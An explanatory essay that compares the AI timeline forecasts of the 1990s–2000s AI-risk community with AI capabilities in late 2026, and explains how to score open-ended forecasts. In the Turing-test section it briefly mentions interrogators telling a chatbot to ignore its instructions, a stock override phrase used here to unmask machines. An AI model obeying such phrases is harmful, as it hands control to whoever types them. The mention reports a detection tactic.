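# How the early AI risk community's timeline forecasts compare with the 2020s

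## Who made the early forecasts and what they predicted

The early AI risk community was a loose network of writers, researchers and mailing-list members who discussed the dangers of machines smarter than people before deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, took off in 2012. Between 1993 and 2012, people in this network and the futurists they read published predictions of when such machines would arrive. The best-known predicted dates fall between 2005 and 2045.

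People were predicting thinking machines before the AI risk community existed. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of these predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, placed the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men projected the growth of computer power until it matched their estimates of the brain's.

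### The people

In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to mailing lists. The Extropians list drew transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and ability, and a second list, SL4, covered similar topics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who posted often on the Extropians list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), created LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. These people read futurists including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Moravec. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reviewed his predictions on a blog at the end of each year.

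The meaning of "risk" changed over time. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and wanted superhuman AI built quickly, before nanotechnology was developed. Some of the earliest forecast dates are therefore the hopes of people who intended to build the AI themselves.

The group was also small. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser sorted, 18 came from what he called a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" of the 1990s, and another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 and mostly published on LessWrong. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser suspected that searchers from another social circle, such as machine learning, would have found a different set. The forecasters also borrowed from one another,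 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Vinge cited Moravec on when computers would match the brain, and Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec.

### What the forecasts were about

These forecasters did not all put dates on the same event.

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do the cognitive work people can do, but this definition leaves open which people and which work. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg used "minimal AGI" for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. "Full AGI" would also manage exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years later. Two forecasters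 who expect the same developments can therefore give dates for "human-level AI" that are several years apart, because they define it differently.

Superintelligence is a higher bar. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open what it would run on but excluded companies and the scientific community, because they perform far worse than one human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation. He also distinguished it from "weak" superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities that runs faster. Vinge drew the same distinction and doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

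The word "singularity" has caused the most confusion, because writers have used it differently. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive technological progress, after which the old models of the future stop working. He listed four ways to get there: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI. By his definition, a singularity could happen without human-level AI. *Singularity*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes Yudkowsky's division of the field into three schools. Kurzweil's followers emphasise the exponential growth of information technology, Vinge's emphasise the limit to prediction,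 and Good's emphasise the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

A seed AI is a program built to set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky coined the term, as he told the Extropians list in November 1999. *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky 1999) describes a program that understands its own source code, rewrites it to become more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to rewrite it again. The cycle would run until the program reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology. A seed AI starts out less capable than a person, so its first version would come before human-level AI. Yudkowsky's forecasts were about the end product, which would come after human-level AI.

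Most of the community expected a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon and Bostrom wrote that broadly human-level AI may arrive this century and that an explosion may follow shortly after. Bostrom had given several reasons in his earlier paper. AIs would help to build better AIs, one AI could copy a skill directly from another, and even without new ideas, a processor twice as fast would yield a mind that thinks twice as fast. Kurzweil expected a much longer gap. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human, and that the singularity would come in about 2045. The poll report *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* says only that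 general AI "might" lead to superintelligence.

### Four forms of forecast

The simplest forecasts give a single date. The best-known example is Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, which goes back to his books of 1999 and 2005, according to the publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer*. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* pointed to about 2010, and his later work put cheap hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s. A single date is easy to remember but doesn't show how sure its author was. Readers also tend to reduce other people's forecasts to single dates. The technology writer Kevin Kelly listed 2005 as Yudkowsky's date for the singularity and 2004 as Bostrom's. But 2005 was the low end of Yudkowsky's range, and 2004 matches the earliest year in which Bostrom thought computers might equal the brain in raw power, which is a different event from superintelligence.

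In 1993, Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, but he didn't say whether "surprised" meant a chance of one in five or one in fifty. Around 2001, the Singularity Institute also gave a range, guessing that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010.

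In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (December 2009), Legg gave about 2025 as the mode, or most likely year, for human-level AI. His mean, the average of all the years weighted by their probability, was 2028, because the chance he gave to the 2030s pulled the average later. He put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he described his probability distribution as log-normal, a lopsided hump with a long tail towards later years. The median of such a distribution, the year with half the probability on each side, lies between the mode and the mean, so his was 2026 or 2027.

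Bostrom's 1997–98 paper outlined "the case for believing" that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, and many readers took this as a prediction. In a March 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

The fourth form is a conditional forecast, in which the date holds only if something else does. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, announced his plan to the Extropians with a target of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". Around the same period he wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the singularity by 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. In the plan, he denied that he was projecting the future. He had picked 2010 as the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, and he noted that it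 was not the most likely date. At about that time, he actually expected a later date. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a reply on the same list, quoted a message in which Yudkowsky called 2020 the "most realistic" date for a seed AI to surpass humanity and 2006 the most optimistic date for his own project.

Legg's 2011 forecast also had a condition, that nothing "crazy", such as a nuclear war, would happen. This is a much weaker condition than Yudkowsky's, since almost every forecast assumes that civilisation will carry on. Yudkowsky's date depended on one organisation finding money and staff, and if it didn't find them, the date could pass without the forecast being tested.

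### The forecasts in order

Forecasters changed their dates, sometimes quickly, so the year of a forecast matters. In January 2001 a correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky had moved his date for the singularity from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". There are also group forecasts, from Kruel's interviews and from surveys of conference attendees in 2009 and 2011.

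| Forecaster | Year made | Event named | Date or range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | About 2010 | Hardware extrapolation |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend |
| Moravec | 1997–98 | Cheap hardware equal to the brain | 2020s | Hardware extrapolation |
| Bostrom | 1997–98 | Superintelligence | By 2033 (a "case", no probability) | Hardware plus neuroscience |
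| Yudkowsky, quoted by den Otter | 1999 | Seed AI surpasses humanity | 2020 | Personal estimate |
| Kurzweil | 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2029 | Hardware extrapolation |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Singularity through seed AI | 2010, if work starts soon | Target for a project |
| Singularity Institute | About 2001 | Its own AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Estimate for own project |
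| Kurzweil, from AI Impacts | 2005 | Singularity | About 2045 | Hardware extrapolation |
| Bostrom | 2008 | Superintelligence | Under 50% by 2033 | Overall judgement |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | Computing power plus neuroscience |
| Conference attendees | 2009 and 2011 | Human-level AI | Many separate answers | Group surveys |
| Legg | 2011 | "Proto-AGI" with mostly learned skills | By the end of 2019 | Reading of current research |
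| Salamon and Bostrom | 2011 | Human-level AI, then an intelligence explosion | Possibly this century | Review of evidence |
| Kruel's interviewees, from Muehlhauser | 2011–12 | Human-level AI | 23 separate forecasts | Similar questions to each |

### The route that few of them expected

The AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which are large sets of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A network learns its skills through training rather than having them written in by hand. A training program shows it examples, measures its errors, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how to change each connection to reduce those errors. A large language model is a very large neural network that is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

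Neural networks were familiar in the 1990s, and Bostrom came closer than most to favoring them. He wanted machines that learn as a child does, from a rich stream of experience. But he wrote that backpropagation worked well only up to a few thousand neurons and "doesn't scale well". He also objected that it needs a detailed correction for every output, and he could not see what would supply those corrections outside narrow, well-defined tasks. (Text prediction avoids this problem because the next word in the document is the correct answer.) He looked to neuroscience instead, and guessed that researchers might know enough about the brain's learning rules by 2012.

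Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of original design and coding, and he rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough. His example of the best AI yet built was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from before the internet era, which had shown promise in areas from game-playing to chip design. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software and did not commit himself to a method. Moravec and Kurzweil could derive their dates from computing power without settling how the software would work, so they could be wrong about the method and still defend their dates.

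Legg is the clearest exception. In 2009 he guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered neural network) and related methods would be powerful enough to fill the role of the brain's cortex in a general AI. He expected the design to include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He had also noticed a paper in which graphics cards sped up the training of such networks about a hundredfold. Language was only one of several basic abilities in his 2011 description of a proto-AGI, alongside vision, sound processing and control of movement.

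## How to score a forecast of something that may not have happened yet

Bostrom made a case for superintelligence by 2033, and Legg's 90% range for human-level AI ran to 2036. As of December 2026, both periods have years left, and people dispute whether today's systems already qualify. Waiting for certainty could take decades, but grading now requires deciding how much credit a forecaster should lose for an event that hasn't happened. Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their solution also works for AI forecasts.

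### The log score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For a forecast of a date, the log score is ln p(t), the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the year t in which the event happened. A forecaster who gave the right year 100% scores 0, one who gave it 10% scores −2.30, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.61. Scores closer to zero are better. The idea goes back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who later made AI forecasts.

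The log score uses a logarithm because it gives a forecaster her best expected score only when she states what she really believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls such a rule "strictly proper". Some simpler rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If her score were the probability she had given to whatever happened, she would average 0.58 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and expect 0.70 by claiming certainty. Under the log score, she averages −0.61 by reporting 70% and −0.76 by reporting 90%. If she claims certainty and the event doesn't happen, she scores minus infinity, the logarithm of zero.

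The Brier score is the best known of the other strictly proper rules. It squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. One objection to the log score is that it gives no credit for a near miss. A forecaster who put all her probability on 2028 gets minus infinity whether the event comes in 2029 or 2090. Gneiting and Raftery describe a long disagreement between some statisticians, who held that only the probability near the true value should count, and atmospheric scientists, who wanted credit for closeness. Whether a rule credits near misses matters less for forecasts that spread probability smoothly over decades, since neighbouring years then have similar probabilities.

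### When the event has not happened

Statisticians call an outcome "right-censored" when they know only that it lies after a certain date. If F(now) is the total probability a forecaster gave to dates up to the present, she gave "not yet" a probability of 1 − F(now), and her interim score is ln(1 − F(now)).

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from a general principle. The grader cannot yet tell which later year the event will fall in, so she merges all later years in the forecast into a single "not yet" outcome and applies the ordinary log score. Two forecasts that agree up to today therefore get the same interim score, however much they differ about later years.

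Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that the log score stays proper when extended in this way, and showed that several popular alternatives don't. One of these, the survival-CRPS, adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome along the timeline. When the study has a fixed end date, a forecaster gets the best score by claiming that the event is certain to happen by then, even if she doubts it. In one example, a false distribution scored 1.646 and the true one 3.884, where lower is better. The log score ranked the same two correctly. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) also proves that an extended log score is strictly proper.

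Rindt and colleagues' proof assumes that the grading date is independent of the event. This assumption is easy to break with AI forecasts, for example by deciding to grade because AI has just had a breakthrough, or because a famous predicted year has just passed without one.

Two invented forecasters, Early and Late, illustrate how the scores work. Both write at the start of 2010. Early gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2020 and 90% before 2030. Late gives it 10% before 2030 and 50% before 2060. Each spreads the probability evenly within each period, so Early assigns 5% to each year of the 2010s and 4% to each year of the 2020s, while Late assigns 0.5% to each year from 2010 through 2029.

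Early gives a 78% chance that the event happens by the end of 2026 (50% for the 2010s, then 4% a year for seven years), which leaves 22% for "not yet". Late gives only an 8.5% chance (0.5% a year for seventeen years), which leaves 91.5%.

| Outcome | Early's probability | Early's score | Late's probability | Late's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet by the end of 2014 | 75% | −0.29 | 97.5% | −0.03 |
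| Not yet by the end of 2019 | 50% | −0.69 | 95% | −0.05 |
| Not yet by the end of 2026 | 22% | −1.51 | 91.5% | −0.09 |
| Not yet by the end of 2029 | 10% | −2.30 | 90% | −0.11 |
| Event in 2018 | 5% | −3.00 | 0.5% | −5.30 |
| Event in 2028 | 4% | −3.22 | 0.5% | −5.30 |

Late leads at every interim check. If human-level AI then arrives in 2028, the final score replaces the interim one and the ranking reverses, because Early gave that year eight times as much probability. (Both final scores look poor beside the interim ones only because naming a single year is much harder than saying "not yet".)

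Interim scores always favour late dates. Until the event happens, the leader is whoever put the least probability on the years that have already passed, whether or not they had good reasons. Someone who says "never" has a perfect score of 0 every year until the event, then drops to minus infinity. Vagueness also helps. Someone who in 2010 spread her probability evenly over the next thousand years would be ahead of both Early and Late at the end of 2026, with a score of −0.02.

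This is consistent with the proof that the rule is proper, because that proof is about the average score over all possible outcomes. If Early's probabilities were correct, the event would happen by the end of 2026 in 78% of cases, and Early would lead Late by an average of 1.42 points. If Late's were correct, Late would lead by an average of 1.12 points. But we can observe only one outcome, so we can't observe this average.

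The gap between two scores measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecast over the other. "Not yet" at the end of 2026 was about four times as probable on Late's view as on Early's, so a reader who had trusted the two equally in 2010 should now favour Late by about four to one. An arrival in 2028 would reverse that to eight to one for Early. Much is still undecided. Given no arrival by the end of 2026, Early's forecast implies a 55% chance of arrival before 2030, and Late's implies less than 2%.

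The starting date can distort comparisons too. Suppose Early had published the same beliefs at the start of 2020, updated only for the fact that nothing had happened in the 2010s. The forecast would then give the 2020s an 80% chance, or 8% a year, and "not yet" at the end of 2026 would score −0.82 instead of −1.51. The score would improve only because it no longer covered the 2010s. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. Vinge, writing in 1993 about greater-than-human intelligence, and Legg, writing in 2009 about human-level AI, forecast different events over different periods, so ranking them by score would mean little.

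A forecast that names a single year, with no probabilities, can't be given a sensible log score. Read literally, it puts 100% on that year, so its score falls to minus infinity if the year ends without the event. The grader can assume a spread around the date, but the score then depends on that assumption. It is safer to report the size of the miss. If someone said 2010 and the event has not happened by the end of 2026, the forecast is already more than sixteen years off, and the error is still growing.

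### Calibration and sharpness

People often call a good forecaster "well calibrated". By the usual definition, given in *Forecast evaluation I* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021), this means that events the forecaster predicts with probability p should happen with relative frequency p. If the forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. A single event has no frequency to compare with the 70%, so Thorarinsdottir states that nobody can assess calibration from one forecast and its outcome. She adds that even with many forecasts, the aim is to detect miscalibration rather than to prove calibration.

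Early gave a 22% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2026. If it doesn't arrive by then, the forecast could still be perfectly calibrated, since events given a 22% chance should happen about one time in five. The forecast could also be badly overconfident, and a single outcome can't distinguish the two.

Scoring many forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because they are all predicting the same event. If twenty people each give a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2015 and it doesn't arrive, a grader learns a lot about the ideas they shared but little about how reliable any one of them would be on other questions.

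A forecast can still "look well calibrated" in a modest sense, which the grader checks by finding where the outcome falls within the forecaster's own distribution. If the event comes in 2028, it falls at about the 84th percentile of Early's distribution and the 9th percentile of Late's. Both are inside the middle 90%, where the outcome of a calibrated forecast should land nine times in ten, so neither reflects badly on the forecast. An event at the 99.9th percentile would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the forecast. Before the event, the grader knows only that its percentile will be higher than F(now), so a forecast starts to look bad when nearly all of its probability is on dates that have already passed.

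This test is too weak to pick the better forecaster. Early and Late both pass it for 2028, although Early gave that year far more probability. The test doesn't measure sharpness, which is how concentrated a distribution is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend judging forecasts by how sharp they are "subject to calibration". Of two calibrated forecasts, the sharper is more useful, but a sharp forecast concentrated on the wrong dates is worse than a vague one.

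They supported this with a simulation of 10,000 predictions. One simulated forecaster knew everything that could be known about each day's conditions and gave the ideal forecast. A second ignored the conditions and always gave the long-run average. Two others made forecasts with built-in errors. When Gneiting and colleagues checked where the outcomes fell within each forecaster's distributions, all four looked almost perfectly calibrated. That test could not separate the best forecaster from the rest with 10,000 outcomes, so it certainly can't with one. The log score does better because it depends on both qualities. A forecaster scores badly if she concentrates on the wrong years or spreads her probability so widely that no year gets much.

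One way to get more outcomes is to grade a forecaster's smaller predictions. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, did this for a survey in which machine-learning researchers had predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, as well as when it would reach human level. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible after five and a half years, and judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.19, where always answering 50% would give 0.25. Levermore then recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon. Both changes worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27.

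That is a much better test than a single date, but it's still small. Only seven tasks fell into the 50% forecast group and one into the 90% group, too few for a reliable calibration curve. Levermore's judgments about which tasks had been achieved were partly subjective, and he found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over five years also do well over forty. Few of the early forecasters left lists of dated milestones, though Legg's 2011 description of a proto-AGI is one exception.

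### How forecasts get misrecorded

All of this assumes that the grader has the right forecast. The best-known list of singularity dates is a warning against taking that for granted. In 2007 Kevin Kelly published *The Maes-Garreau Point* on his site, The Technium. The essay is about a suspicion that forecasters place the singularity just in time to save their own lives. The idea came from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by transferring their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993 she plotted the dates they had predicted for this against the years they would each turn seventy, and the two matched. She never wrote up the talk or kept the data.

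Kelly and a researcher gathered every prediction of the singularity they could find, along with the birth dates of the people who made them. He then proposed the "Maes-Garreau Law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the predictor's lifetime. His evidence was thin. Only half of the predictions put the singularity before the predictor's death, even assuming that everyone would live to 100. He also wrote that he hadn't tested the law on many other predictions.

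The bigger problem was that Kelly gave each person one date, listing Bostrom at 2004 and Yudkowsky at 2005. Bostrom had spread his probability widely over the twenty-first century, with a good deal of it beyond 2100, and no single year could represent that, least of all one so early. Scored by those dates, both men already seemed to have failed by 2007, when the list appeared, although most of Yudkowsky's range and nearly all of Bostrom's distribution still lay ahead.

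Single dates also undermine the purpose of Kelly's list. A person whose distribution runs far past her own death is evidence against the law, but reducing her forecast to an early year makes her count as evidence for it. Critics pointed out these errors in December 2009, in the LessWrong comments on Salamon's recruitment post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009). They suggested writing to living forecasters to ask how much probability they gave to each period.

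The same thing would happen to Early if a list gave only one year for each forecast. The list would probably give 2020, when Early's probability reaches 50%. In 2021 readers would count the forecast as a failure, even though Early had said the event was as likely to come after that date as before it.

Even a careful survey can record different forecasts from the same people, depending on how it words the question. Levermore quotes an example from the team behind the 2016 survey. When the team asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years. When it asked how likely human-level AI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Across ten narrow tasks that Levermore sampled, the second wording produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. Because the wording can move a median date by years, a grader needs to know the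 question as well as the answer.

### Which forecasts get graded

The last problem is selection bias. People remember a bold date like "the singularity will come in 2045" better than a lopsided distribution with a long tail, because the date is easier to quote. Kelly's search was probably biased too, because he looked for people who had predicted a "singularity". It would tend to miss those who expected superhuman machines but never used the word, and those who thought the matter too distant to be worth a public prediction.

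Statisticians have studied a related bias, in which people choose which forecasts to examine based on what happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2007–08 financial crisis. Afterward, the public saw the economists who had predicted it as more skilled than others, but few people asked how many other crises they had predicted. The paper points out that if graders look only at cases where disaster struck, a forecaster does well by always predicting disaster.

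Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers. One forecaster made the best possible prediction of each number, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. They then kept only the cases with the highest outcomes, about 5% of the total. On those cases the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. The reversal also appeared in real economic data, where the model that best predicted American growth and inflation overall looked poor when they graded it on extreme quarters alone. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters who know they will be graded only after a striking event have a reason to exaggerate its probability, since nobody will check the forecast if the event doesn't happen.

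With AI timelines, the bias has run in both directions. As long as human-level AI has clearly not arrived, every forecast date that has passed was too early. Suppose that in 2009 ten people each named a different year, five years apart, from 2010 to 2055, and that the event will come in 2030. At the end of 2026, four of the ten dates have passed and all four are wrong. An observer who looks only at those four will conclude that AI forecasters are always too optimistic, though one of the ten is right and five named dates that are too late. After the event, the bias will reverse. People will remember whoever named the right year, even by luck, and forget the early failures.

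Lerch and colleagues recommend grading every available case. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* adds that forecasts should be grouped by what people predicted, never by what happened. For AI timelines, that means collecting every forecast that gave, say, a 50% chance by 2030, famous or not, before checking how they did. No one can now do this completely for the years before 2012, because the forecasts that survive are mostly those that somebody found striking enough to quote or that a later searcher happened to know where to find.

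## What AI can do in December 2026, and which milestones that settles

By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but they were still worse than people at some work that requires judgement. This unevenness affects how the early forecasts are scored. A machine has passed the standard Turing test, but superintelligence and the singularity have not arrived. People still disagree about whether AI has reached human level, partly because they define it differently.

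### Conversation

The best evidence on conversation comes from a controlled experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would pick the machine half the time.

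Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s included for comparison, only 23% of the time, which shows that they were not just guessing.

The two successful models were instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang and doesn't know much. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Jones and Bergen think this reliance on a persona matters little, since developers could train a model to behave that way all the time. The interrogators also made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see the reaction, or tried a known trick for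 derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions.

The improvement was quick. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported an earlier online test in which the best version of GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in 49.7% of games, while real people convinced them in 66%.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind it, the best score in late 2024 was 2%. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised that to 24%, and by the end of 2025 the record was 40.7%. Benjamin Todd, a writer who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that it had reached 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 98% on Tier 4, the research-level part. According to henry's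 article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before.

Somebody already knows the answer to every FrontierMath problem of this kind. Todd had expected a gap between solving such problems and producing new mathematics, but it turned out to be small. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

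Hardly anyone had forecast this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this calibre was about 2054. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### Software, judgement and forecasting

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's software ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon in early 2026 was about five hours. Another model, released two and a half months after the one that set that record, had a horizon of about twelve hours, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite contained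 few very long tasks.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

These figures depend heavily on how reliable the work has to be. In May 2026 the longest measured horizon at an 80% success rate was 3 hours and 6 minutes, while a model had already reached twelve hours at 50%.

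The November update also tested judgement, and the models did worse at it. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely cause is that developers train the models with reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success. A computer can supply that signal for a proof or a program, but it is much harder to provide for the choice of a research direction, where success is vague or takes years to confirm.

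Predicting world events falls in between, since the answer is clear but arrives late. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* reports that in a contest covering the last quarter of 2024, the median forecast of a group of professionals was more accurate than all 32 AI systems that answered enough questions. Metaculus also ran four bots that differed only in their language model, and the bots with newer models were more accurate. The contest is now two years old, so it doesn't show how professionals would do against the systems of late 2026.

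### Physical work

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, so machines can already do one demanding physical job. But their software is specialised for driving, so it counts for little under a definition that requires one system to do many kinds of work.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ on whether to include physical work. If robots can't tidy a kitchen, that is enough to show that human-level AI hasn't arrived under a definition that covers every human job, but it isn't evidence against its arrival under the many recent definitions that leave physical work out.

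### The Turing test

A machine passed Turing's test in 2025, by the usual reading of his 1950 paper. Jones and Bergen used the three-party format with a five-minute limit and ordinary people as judges, which they describe as the standard version. But Turing left many details open, including who the judges should be and how much they should know.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the machines might be easier to catch in stricter versions of the test, with longer games, expert judges or cash rewards for correct answers. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor calls for a much longer test. A forecast that named only "the Turing test" has come true, but one that specified hours of expert questioning would have to be tested separately.

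The Turing test also turned out to measure something narrower than many forecasters assumed. Kurzweil used it as a marker for human-level AI, but the 2025 passes don't establish that human-level AI arrived that year. The models that passed did so partly by seeming less knowledgeable than they were, and they were far weaker than the systems of late 2026.

### Human-level AI

Four academics argue in a *Nature* Comment that human-level AI is already here: the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test studies). In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their argument that no person is good at everything or free from error, so it is unfair to require either of a machine. They reason that if ordinary people have general intelligence, then so do current language models.

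They support this with increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. They judged that the leading models had reached both. They don't require the highest level, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people ever reach it. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have since strengthened their case, at least in that field.

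The main objection is that this bar is a poor measure of whether AI can replace people at work, which is what many forecasters had in mind. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a definition based on jobs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

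The word "every" makes this standard very hard to meet. A system that beats nearly all programmers, accountants and translators would still fail if it were worse than good researchers at deciding what to study and such decisions made up more than a tenth of a researcher's tasks. METR's results on judgement suggest that today's systems would fail for this reason.

In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining the two answers gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Because the forecast depends on the panel's agreement, it reflects expert opinion as well as technology.

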